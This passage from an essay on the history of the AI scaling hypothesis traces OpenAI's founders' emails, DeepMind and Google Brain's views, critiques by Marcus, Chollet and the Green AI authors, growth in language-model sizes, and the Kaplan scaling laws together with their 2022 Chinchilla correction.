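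Sutskever's argument resembles the strong scaling hypothesis but is narrower. It covers tasks people do in a fraction of a second, such as recognising a face, but not proving a theorem or planning a journey. It also assumes a large set of examples for each task. He stated the gains claim with unusual confidence and extended it to every quick act of perception.

Dario Amodei's document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" went further. It circulated inside OpenAI, and Amodei described it years later in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The hypothesis was that clever new techniques matter little and only a few things matter much. Amodei thinks he listed seven:

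1. the amount of raw computing power
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long the training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal in a game
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that a very large training run doesn't break down

Only some of these concern size. The fifth excludes most of what machine learning researchers were doing, and the last two are engineering problems that took years of invention to solve. But none is a module for reasoning or memory. Amodei says the document was not specifically about language models, since people at the time were also scaling up robotics and game-playing.

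Amodei's dates for the document conflict. He told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that he wrote the document when the first GPT model, which OpenAI announced in June 2018, had "just come out". He places Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", published in March 2019, "a couple years later", which fits 2017 better. He may have had an internal version of GPT in mind, since he also remembers a colleague working on it in 2017, but he doesn't say so. The document is about two years older than GPT-3 if he wrote it in mid-2018, and roughly three years older if he wrote it in 2017. A larger problem than the date is that he gave this description in 2026, after he had built a company on the idea.

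In the same interview, Amodei recalls that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he was unsure what they would lead to and put the chance of success at about 50%. He says he claimed at the time that success was much more likely than anyone else thought. Someone who believed that had reason to spend heavily even at those odds.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

OpenAI's private emails from 2016 to 2018 are better evidence than any recollection. They became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued the company. OpenAI (2024) published a selection to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others from the court case. OpenAI had an interest in choosing emails that stressed how much computing power it needed, so passages that play down computing power deserve particular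 attention.

In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised the field was taking so long to work out how machines could learn concepts. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He wrote that computers might also be too slow, but there was no way to tell. Large clusters of machines were well worth having, he added, but they mattered less than talented people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described the company's founding belief that deep learning would keep improving with scale as almost religious (quoted in MacKenzie 2026, *AI's Scale*). Sutskever's reply suggests that he did not fully share that belief two months after the company's launch.

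By June 2017 Sutskever gave computing power a much larger role, telling Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In the past, he explained, a large cluster had let a laboratory run many small experiments at once. That was only a modest advantage, and a university could still compete with Google. Now, he said, engineers had learned to link hundreds of processors to run a single experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could manage in similar time. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

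In a longer memo in July, Sutskever wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been "right all along" and had only lacked modern hardware. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million a year to run. He wrote that hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

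This is a clear commitment to the spending claim, nearly three years before GPT-3. The same memo says that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas". Sutskever wanted to know how a system could use what it had learned about one thing to learn another, be made curious, discover underlying causes, and cope with situations unlike its training. He compared the hardware to a particle accelerator, which doesn't do the physics but is necessary however clever the physicists are. He expected that researchers with enough computing power would find the right algorithm within two to four years of experimenting.

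Gwern's essay attributes very similar reasoning to DeepMind, which supposedly valued computing power as "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms". Judging by this memo, Sutskever thought much the same in 2017, though he was more impatient and expected the missing ideas to be few and easy to find.

OpenAI's early bet was also not mainly on language. In his June update, Sutskever called self-play "a key path to AGI". In self-play, copies of a program compete against one another, so the opponents get stronger as the program improves, and simple rules can produce endless new problems. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI had a credible path to AGI through self-play, which he thought DeepMind's AlphaGo and OpenAI's Dota 2 player had validated. He proposed building custom chips and a massive data centre. Language came up in a December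 2018 message from Altman, who reported fast progress and hoped for "short stories and a good dialogue bot" in the following year.

Sutskever's forecasts were too optimistic. He wrote in July 2017 that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should have proved a long-standing conjecture, and programs should be consistently winning programming competitions. None of this had happened by July 2020. Someone at Google who read the memo at the time could have dismissed it without being closed-minded.

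Musk accepted the spending claim more completely than anyone, though he had no technical theory of his own beyond linking many networks together. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." His reason was that OpenAI was competing with Google and, he thought, had no chance of matching it.

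### Public commitments, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI made part of this argument public in May 2018, when *AI and compute* reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as chips had historically done, it would have grown sevenfold.

The starting point was AlexNet, the image recogniser that began the deep learning boom in 2012, and the end point was AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. Its designers' hardware could do 1.58 × 10^−3 petaflop a second per chip at best, and OpenAI assumed that the network used a third of this:

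2 chips × 0.00158 petaflops × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

AlphaGo Zero's estimated 1,860 petaflop/s-days is about 320,000 times as much. Some of the growth came from better chips, but most came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

OpenAI's fuller analysis, headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, says that more computation seems to improve performance predictably within many current domains, which amounts to the gains and predictability claims. It also concedes that massive computation sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. An appendix lists important results that had needed very little computing power, including the original transformer, the design on which OpenAI would build every GPT model. The transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while Google's neural translation system had taken about 79, nearly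 900 times as much.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company with capped returns for investors, and said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The emails support Gwern's view that the cost of scaling forced the change. Brockman had proposed a for-profit company for "AI research + hardware" in July 2017. In another account of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI said it had realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. It put its total donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

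Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, but the two companies had dealt with each other before. Under draft terms from September 2016 in the email archives, OpenAI would pay $10 million for computing time listed at $60 million and would help promote Microsoft's cloud services. Musk objected to the promotion, and Microsoft offered a deal for $50 million without it. The terms present the arrangement as a way to attract developers, so the discount is poor evidence of belief in scaling. By 2019 OpenAI's request was more specific. It told Microsoft that its systems would grow far more powerful with more data and computing resources, according to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at the company were "very skeptical".

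Scott gave a further reason in an email to Microsoft's leaders in June 2019, which became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. He had at first been dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, but became "very, very worried" when he found how far Microsoft was behind Google in training large models. Microsoft had needed six months to reproduce one of Google's language models because its own machines weren't adequate. A company can invest because it believes its main rival can train models that it can't, even if it doesn't believe that scaling leads to AGI.

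In February 2020, three months before GPT-3, the journalist Karen Hao published a report on OpenAI in *MIT Technology Review*. She described two theories of how to reach AGI: either all the necessary techniques exist and researchers need to scale and assemble them, or the field needs a new paradigm. She wrote that most researchers fell somewhere between the two, while OpenAI had consistently been almost entirely at the scaling end. Brockman and Sutskever denied that scaling was their only strategy. Hao also reported that Amodei ran the research as a portfolio of bets, with the language and robotics teams pursuing opposed theories of intelligence.

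Hao's reporting is some of the best evidence in the dispute, because Hao was an outsider and published before anyone knew how GPT-3 would turn out. It supports the view that OpenAI's position was unusual, but it also shows that an attentive reader of the technology press could have known about that position.

### What DeepMind and Google Brain believed

Gwern argues that Google failed to build GPT-3 first because its two AI laboratories did not believe in the scaling hypothesis. DeepMind's publications mostly support this. In July 2017, the month of Sutskever's memo, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and three colleagues published "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" in the journal *Neuron*. They argued that AI researchers should look to the brain for new algorithms, and listed abilities that machines still lacked, including learning efficiently from few examples, transferring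 knowledge to new situations, imagining and planning.

The list overlaps heavily with Sutskever's, but the two laboratories differed about how to get the missing abilities. Hassabis and his colleagues expected to learn the answers partly from neuroscience, while Sutskever expected the answers to come from bigger experiments.

DeepMind was willing to pay for scale. It lost about £470 million in 2018, several times the total OpenAI had ever raised in donations. DeepMind accepted the gains claim and the weak version of the route claim, but it accepted the spending claim only for selected projects such as AlphaGo Zero.

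People at DeepMind disagreed about scaling, however. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn from reward), had worked with the company since 2017, when it opened an office near his university in Alberta. He was at DeepMind when he wrote "The Bitter Lesson", which became the best-known text of the scaling camp.

Google Brain fits Gwern's description less well. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published "Outrageously Large Neural Networks". They wrote that exploiting scale in both training data and model size had been central to the success of deep learning, and they trained language models with up to 137 billion parameters. These were mixture-of-experts models, in which each input passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the count isn't comparable with GPT-3's 175 billion. Still, more than three years before GPT-3,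 the lab already knew that size might help.

Some researchers at Brain also looked beyond narrow products. In June 2017 several of them published "One Model To Learn Them All", which described a single network trained on image recognition, speech recognition and translation together. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked part-time at Google, told *Wired* in 2019 that the disappointing performance of early neural networks was "mainly a question of scale", as quoted by MacKenzie. In October 2019 the Google group behind T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, cited Sutton's essay when discussing whether to scale up.

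Google also spent a lot of computing power on searching for better designs. In a 2016 project on architecture search, a program proposed 12,800 networks and trained each one to see which worked best. OpenAI estimated that the project used 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days of computing power, at least 240 times as much as training the original transformer. A researcher who believed that existing designs only needed to be bigger would probably have put that computing power into a single network.

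Gwern's charge that Google lacked conviction is therefore partly right. Google Brain's researchers accepted the gains claim and had built enormous models, and some were interested in general ones. But neither Google laboratory had published a plan to reach general intelligence by enlarging one simple network, or reorganised itself to fund one. A lack of conviction is also only one possible explanation. Google had a profitable search business and many research groups competing for its machines, while a small company with one big idea had little to lose by concentrating on it. Gwern makes this last point too, arguing that OpenAI gave up little by trying another approach because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own.

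### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton based "The Bitter Lesson" on the history of AI research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but then progress levelled off, and more general methods that could use much more computation overtook theirs. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning, and concluded that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered.

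The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in a post called "A Better Lesson". He argued that the successes Sutton cited had needed a great deal of human ingenuity. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition, recognise a cat wherever it appears in a picture because people designed them to treat every part of the picture alike. People also had to design the architecture for each problem and collect huge datasets, whereas a child would need only a few examples. Brooks added that chips were no longer improving at the old rate, and that the brain runs on about 20 watts. He wanted comparisons between approaches to count everything each one needs, including the human work.

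Sutton had partly anticipated the first point. He acknowledged that modern vision networks build in convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but observed that they build in much less than their predecessors and work much better. Brooks was right that the field did not yet have a method free of human design, but Sutton claimed only that it had moved in that direction. The cost of energy and chips is a stronger objection, because Sutton assumed that computation would keep getting exponentially cheaper.

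Neither essay settles the route claim. Amodei regards his own hypothesis as basically the same as Sutton's, but Sutton recommended general methods that scale and never said that the field already had the right ones. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, reports that he is unpersuaded by language models. In Patel's suggested paraphrase of the objection, a system with the real core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built training environments. "The Bitter Lesson" is compatible with both the strong and the weak scaling hypothesis, which may help explain why people in both camps cite it. Brooks granted that learning from large datasets had produced real successes, but he disagreed that researchers should therefore rely on more computation to produce the rest.

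### Would more data fix generalisation?

In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", which listed ten concerns. Most of them stem from the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. Marcus argued that a network does well on cases that lie among its training examples but often fails on cases outside them. One of his illustrations was a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout at a superhuman level. It appeared to have learned to tunnel through a wall of bricks, but its performance collapsed after experimenters moved the paddle slightly, a change that a person who understood the game would hardly have noticed.

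Marcus accepted that scale brings gains, writing that with infinite data and infinite computing power there might be little need for any technique other than deep learning. But he denied that scale alone would lead to general intelligence, arguing that deep learning would need help from other methods, such as the manipulation of explicit symbols.

Believers in scale could answer that his examples came from narrowly trained networks, and that broader training would bring new cases within the range of the training data. Experiments before GPT-3 gave this some support. OpenAI researchers built video games that generate new levels automatically, and trained programs on different numbers of levels. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and did badly on others, while programs trained on thousands began to cope with levels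 they had never seen. In his interview with Patel, Amodei describes the same pattern in text. The first GPT learned from a narrow collection of books and didn't carry over well to other kinds of writing, whereas a model trained on a broad sample of the internet did.

Gwern's explanation is that a network trained on little data will memorise a few thousand sums because that is easier than learning to add. It can't store every sum that appears in a large part of the internet, and at some point learning to add becomes the easier way to predict the text. On this view, the failures that Marcus described result from easy training, and harder, more varied training fixes them.

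This is a good reply to the examples, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Marcus could say that the new levels still came from the same generator as the old ones, and that the real world will always produce situations outside any dataset. The disagreement is over how much of the world's variety a dataset can cover, and whether what a network learns from it extends to the rest. Nobody could settle that in 2018, and reasonable people could disagree.

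François Chollet's objection, made in November 2019, would still have applied if Marcus's problem had been completely solved. He accepted that a system could acquire any skill with enough data, but argued that skill was the wrong thing to measure if the amount of training was unlimited. A supporter of scaling can reply that people don't start from nothing. Amodei argues that evolution has given the human brain a great deal of structure, while a language model starts from random numbers, so its initial training should count as something between evolution and an individual's learning. It would then be fairer to compare how quickly a person learns a task with how quickly the trained model learns one from material in its prompt.

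Chollet had allowed for part of this. His definition of intelligence takes account of a system's built-in knowledge as well as its experience, so he would count whatever evolution supplied as a head start. Amodei concedes that the gap is real, since models train on trillions of words and no person ever sees that many, but he calls it a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. That attitude is sensible for someone who wants a useful machine, but Chollet wanted to know what intelligence is, and the puzzle was central to that question.

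### Could anyone afford it?

Some critics were mainly concerned with cost. In July 2018, two months after "AI and compute", Carey (2018) argued in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. He thought the trend could last ten years at most, and perhaps only three and a half.

If the computation used in the largest experiments doubles every 3.4 months, it grows about 11.5 times a year. Even if the price of computation halves every two years, the cost of the largest experiment still rises about eightfold a year. At that rate, a $5 million experiment would cost $40 million after one year, $20 billion after four, and well over $1 trillion after six. Some people concluded that if AGI had not arrived by about 2025, investors would lose patience and the field would slump.

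OpenAI had already acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend. But it wrote that the largest training runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. It thought the growth could continue for several more years with enough economic incentive.

In July 2019 Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni, who worked at or with the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, took up the same trend in a paper called "Green AI". They gave a formula for the cost of producing a result:

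cost ∝ E × D × H

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments run to tune the system. Tripling all three means the result takes 27 times as much computation. The paper contrasted "Red AI", which uses more computing power to gain accuracy, with research that treats efficiency as a goal. In a sample of 60 papers from leading conferences, 75% to 90% aimed at accuracy rather than efficiency, depending on the conference.

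Schwartz and his colleagues accepted that more computing power improves accuracy, but pointed out that each equal gain requires multiplying the resources again. They thus used something close to the predictability claim to argue against the spending claim. They also saw value in expensive research, and mainly wanted researchers to report how much computation they had used, so that universities and small companies could still compete. They largely did not address the route claim.

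Jerome Pesenti's objection carried more weight in practice, because he ran AI at Facebook and controlled one of the few budgets that could have paid for a model like GPT-3. He told *Wired* in December 2019 that deep learning "tends to behave better" when scaled and can solve broader tasks, which is the gains claim. But he also said that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold a year, and that in many ways the field had already hit the wall. An experiment might now cost seven figures, he said, but would never cost nine or ten because nobody could afford it.

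Pesenti was wrong that training costs would not reach nine figures. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Pesenti had assumed that budgets were limited to what a research department could justify in 2019, but companies will spend far more on a product they expect to sell. MacKenzie cites estimates that global spending on data centres will total $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028.

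But the critics were right that the trend in "AI and compute" couldn't last, and it broke down almost at once. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have grown about 550-fold in that time, to roughly a million petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, less than twice AlphaGo Zero's total.

Later researchers with data on many more systems concluded that OpenAI had overestimated the growth rate. They excluded AlphaGo Zero as an outlier, because ending the trend line on it made the line too steep. According to MacKenzie, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, estimates that computation has grown four to five times a year since the early 2010s, doubling about every five to six months. If computation grows fourfold a year and prices fall at the same rate as before, the cost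 of the largest experiment rises a little under threefold a year. After four years, the $5 million experiment would cost about $320 million instead of $20 billion, which is still expensive but something a large technology company can afford.

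## Larger language models and the scaling laws, 2018 to February 2020

Between June 2018 and February 2020, four companies made transformer language models about 150 times larger. The table lists the main steps, along with Meena, a smaller Google chatbot whose makers asked directly whether size was enough.

| Model | Date | Maker | Parameters | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | OpenAI | 110 million | Improve language understanding by training on plain text first |
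| BERT | October 2018 | Google | 340 million | Raise scores on language-understanding tests |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | Scale up GPT and treat many tasks as text prediction |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | Demonstrate software for training very large models |
| T5 | October 2019 | Google | 11 billion | Compare training methods, then set records with the best |
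| Meena | January 2020 | Google | 2.6 billion | Hold a sensible conversation on any subject |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion | Set records, improve Microsoft products and show off its training software |

### What the makers wanted

Of the four companies, only OpenAI had set out to build general intelligence, and even OpenAI gave its first GPT report a modest title, "Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning". The other three mostly wanted better scores on benchmarks (standard tests with public rankings), software that could train larger models, or features for their products.

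BERT learned to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT predicted the next word. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues reported records on eleven language tasks and also tested the effect of size. Going from a small network of 3 layers to a wider one of 24 raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.6% on a test of whether one sentence implies another. On a test with only 3,600 training examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.8%. They wrote that it had "long been known" that larger models do better on large-scale tasks such as translation. They thought their new finding was that very large models also help on tasks with very little data.

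This clearly states the gains claim, 19 months before GPT-3. But the same paper also gave Google's researchers reason to think that OpenAI was enlarging the weaker design. The smaller version of BERT had the same number of parameters as GPT and averaged 79.6 on a collection of language tests, against GPT's 75.1. Tripling BERT's size added only 2.5 points. BERT had more training text than GPT, which accounts for part of its lead. When models were trained on identical text, however, one that learned by filling in blanks scored 87.9 on a reading test, while one that learned by predicting from left to right, as GPT did, scored 77.8.

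NVIDIA, which makes GPUs, built an 8.3-billion-parameter model similar in design to GPT-2, mainly to test software. A model that size doesn't fit in the memory of one GPU, so Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, split the arithmetic inside each layer across eight GPUs. They trained on 512 GPUs at once and kept 76% of the efficiency of a single GPU. The model showed that the method worked and also set two records.

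Megatron-LM also reported that models built like BERT got worse as they grew. Moving one component, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, made larger models do better instead. A laboratory that had tried a bigger BERT without this change might have concluded that scaling had stopped working.

Microsoft combined NVIDIA's software with its own DeepSpeed, which cut the number of GPUs needed from 1,024 to 256. *Turing-NLG*, Microsoft's post announcing the model, said that the company was following "the trend that larger natural language models lead to better results". It described uses in Office, chatbots and digital assistants. It also argued that bigger models trained on more varied text handle more tasks and need fewer examples of each, so one large shared model is more efficient than a separate model for every task. The reasoning behind GPT-3, which came out three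 months later, was similar. Only eight months before the post, Microsoft's technology chief had worried about how far the company was behind Google.

### Google's tests of size

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) developed T5 by comparing methods. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, they tested ways to use four times as much computing power. Their starting model scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language-understanding tests. Training it four times as long raised the score to 74.7, doubling both its size and its training raised it to 77.2, and making it four times larger raised it to 78.0. Averaging the predictions of four separate models, which takes just as much computing power, raised it to only 71.7.

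The full T5 scored 88.9, just short of the human score of 89.8, and set records on 18 of 24 tasks, but none in translation. On English to German, the version with 770 million parameters scored 32.0 and the version with 11 billion scored 32.1, both below the existing record of 33.8. The researchers suggested that scale and training on English text might not be enough to match more sophisticated translation methods.

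They also measured how much of T5's success came from scale. Training the starting model on about 30 times as much text raised its SuperGLUE score by 2.5 points. Adding their improvements to the training method, with the model size and amount of text held fixed, raised it another 1.7 points. Google's researchers had good evidence both for scaling and for continuing to look for better methods. Which to prioritize would depend on which source of gains was running out faster.

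*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which presented Google's Meena chatbot, came closest to addressing whether scaling was the path to advanced AI. It called free conversation a hallmark of human intelligence and probably a requirement for true artificial intelligence. Earlier chatbots often combined several hand-built components. The paper described it as an "open question" whether enlarging a single network and giving it more data would be enough, or whether other components would be needed too.

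Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. The average of the two scores was 86% for people, 72% for Meena and 56% for the best older chatbot. Across versions of Meena, the score rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. Perplexity is the loss restated as a number of equally likely choices. The group believed it had answered the open question in favour of one large network. But it also used a filter and a better way of choosing replies to raise Meena's score from 72% to 79%, and it warned that the straight line might not continue.

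Meena also shows that Google was willing to pay for large training runs. Google trained the 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot for 30 days on 2,048 cores of its own AI chips, going through the same 40 billion words 164 times. At six operations per parameter per token, this comes to as much as 1,800 petaflop/s-days, around half of what GPT-3 took. The estimate is crude and probably somewhat high, but the computing power was evidently on the scale of GPT-3's.

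### A joint formula for data and size

Each of these projects compared a few models, but a company deciding whether to build a model 100 times larger needs a formula that predicts how models of untried sizes will perform. In 2017, Baidu researchers measured how error falls with more data, but they had to search for the best model at each data size, including the largest and most expensive.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, modelled data and size together. Leaving aside a correction for models so small that they are only guessing, their formula is

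error = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no amount of either can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted for each task. The second term is the error due to the model being too small, and the third is the error due to having too little data. A network of fixed size stops improving as its data grows because more data reduces only the third term. If the second term is 0.3 and the third is 0.05, unlimited data can remove only 0.05 of the error.

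The group, based mainly at MIT, tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets. They took a standard network for each, shrank it repeatedly by a factor of four, and trained every version on progressively smaller fractions of the data. They then fitted the formula only to runs with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and used it to predict the errors of larger runs. The predictions were accurate to within about 4.5% on average for a large image dataset and 0.5% for a dataset of Wikipedia text.

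This is good independent evidence for the predictability claim, but the largest networks had only tens of millions of parameters, so the study couldn't show whether the formula would hold for billions. The group also pointed out that one could use such a formula to calculate which combination of size and data needs the least compute to reach a given error, and cited the "Green AI" paper on why this would be worth doing. Four months later, OpenAI published an answer for language models, which had to be corrected in 2022.

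### The OpenAI scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to the full collection. They excluded the parameters that store the vocabulary from their counts, because including them blurred the trend.

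They found three power laws, one for each resource. Each law holds when the resource in question is the only one in short supply.

| Limited resource | Loss | Effect of doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% lower | 9,000 times |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% lower | 1,500 times |
| Training compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3% lower | 1 million times |

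The large constants are the values at which each formula would give a loss of exactly 1. They change with how the text is divided into tokens, so they have no deep meaning. The compute law assumes that the researcher splits the compute budget optimally between model size and data.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape had little effect on its performance. Researchers had put a lot of work into choosing between many narrow layers and a few wide ones, but a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2, which has 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. The type of network did matter. Recurrent networks, the type behind Baidu's language results, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. The findings therefore support the view that researchers could stop refining the transformer's design,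 though this depended on the transformer having already been invented.

The curves also held on text unlike the training data. Models trained only on web pages had a somewhat higher loss on books and Wikipedia, but as the models grew, that loss fell almost in parallel with the loss on web pages.

The study's most influential advice was to use a fixed amount of computation to train a large model and stop early. Large models learn more from each token than small ones, so a large model stopped early can beat a small one trained until it no longer improves. The best time to stop was when the loss was about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Compared with the usual practice of training to within about 2% of that level, this gave the same result with a model 2.7 times larger, about an eighth as many training steps, and 65% less computation.

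According to these fits, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." This was a much more direct argument for building something like GPT-3 than anything in the Baidu paper.

They also estimated where the trend would have to break down. Their recipe increases the training data so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two laws conflict at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, although the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. They suggested that a transformer might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 would use more than a third of that computation, so they were forecasting perhaps only one more large increase in scale.

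### What a forecast of loss leaves out

The size law makes it possible to work out roughly what OpenAI could expect from GPT-3. Going from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion is an increase of about 117 times. With ample data, the loss should be multiplied by

117^−0.076 ≈ 0.70

The loss would fall by about 30%, from 2.3 to 1.6. Perplexity would fall from about ten to five, equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens instead of ten. The 1.6 figure is somewhat optimistic, because the size law applies to models trained until they have almost stopped improving. The compute law gives a loss of about 1.76 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

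Because the loss is an average over all tokens, neither number shows what the model will be able to do. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives to the right answers rises from one in a thousand to nearly one. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0007.

A smooth improvement in prediction can also produce a sudden jump in a test score. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 95% per token, that rises to about 60%.

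Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that researchers would have to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks, and that smooth curves might hide what looked like qualitative changes. The evidence available in early 2020 was mixed. Meena's conversation had improved closely in line with reductions in its loss, while T5's translation into German had barely improved when the model was made 14 times larger. A reader could not tell from the curves in the scaling-laws paper whether a model of 175 billion parameters would be able to add, translate or reason.

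### The correction of 2022

The advice to put most of a larger compute budget into model size was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

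One of their three methods used the same basic formula as Rosenfeld's group, with a term for size and a term for data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so for a fixed budget a larger model must see fewer tokens. The best choice is the point where moving a little more of the budget to either side would no longer help, which gives

N ∝ C^(q/(p+q)) and D ∝ C^(p/(p+q))

If the exponents p and q are equal, model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) both grow as the square root of the compute budget. DeepMind estimated the exponent for model size at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, while OpenAI had estimated it at 0.73.

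*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, notes that OpenAI's preference for size looks odd next to its own laws, in which data lowers the loss faster than parameters do. The preference is partly explained by the fact that if data goes further, the model needs less of it, which leaves more of the budget for size. But putting OpenAI's exponents of 0.076 and 0.095 into the formula above gives only 0.56, much closer to DeepMind's answer than to OpenAI's 0.73. OpenAI had obtained the higher figure from the way the loss fell during training.

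Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind thought those measurements were flawed. During training, researchers gradually reduce how much each step changes the parameters, and a model does best when this reduction finishes just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had used the same long schedule for all their models, so measurements taken partway through made short training look worse than it was. At small budgets this would favour small models trained for a long time, so the best size seemed to rise faster with the budget than it did. Many of the OpenAI models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the trend bends at larger sizes.

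To test its conclusion, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0% and GPT-3's 43.9%. In 2021, competitive forecasters expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher on four of the subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

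The best model for the computation OpenAI spent on GPT-3 would have more than 300 billion parameters according to the 2020 fits, but about 50 billion, trained on about a trillion tokens, according to DeepMind's correction. OpenAI was right that a much larger model would have a lower loss than its earlier ones, but it could have got a better model for the same money by training one smaller than GPT-3 on more text. T5 had erred in the opposite direction, with too few parameters (11 billion) for its trillion training tokens.

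A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), re-examined DeepMind's third estimate, whose reported range of 0.454 to 0.455 is remarkably narrow for about 400 training runs. The other two methods support the main recommendation, so it doesn't depend on that estimate. Developers now also consider the cost of running a model after training it, which favours smaller models trained on even more text. The 2026 overview still presents the laws as formulas fitted to measurements. Kaplan and colleagues had admitted in 2020 that it was hard to know when to trust the laws without a theory behind them.

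### Who had reason to expect predictable returns

By February 2020, hardly any of the companies building language models disputed that larger models performed better. Google's researchers said this had long been known, Microsoft called it a trend, and NVIDIA was selling chips to people training larger models.

The predictability claim had much narrower support. Rosenfeld's group had established it independently, but only for small networks. For models with up to a billion parameters or more, the strongest evidence came from OpenAI, where some people worked on both the scaling laws and GPT-3, including Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan and colleagues say they had completed their work before the results from Rosenfeld's group appeared. This suggests that OpenAI had its scaling curves well before January 2020, and fits Amodei's recollection of seeing scaling results in 2019.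 Other companies had only four months to act on the published laws before GPT-3 came out.

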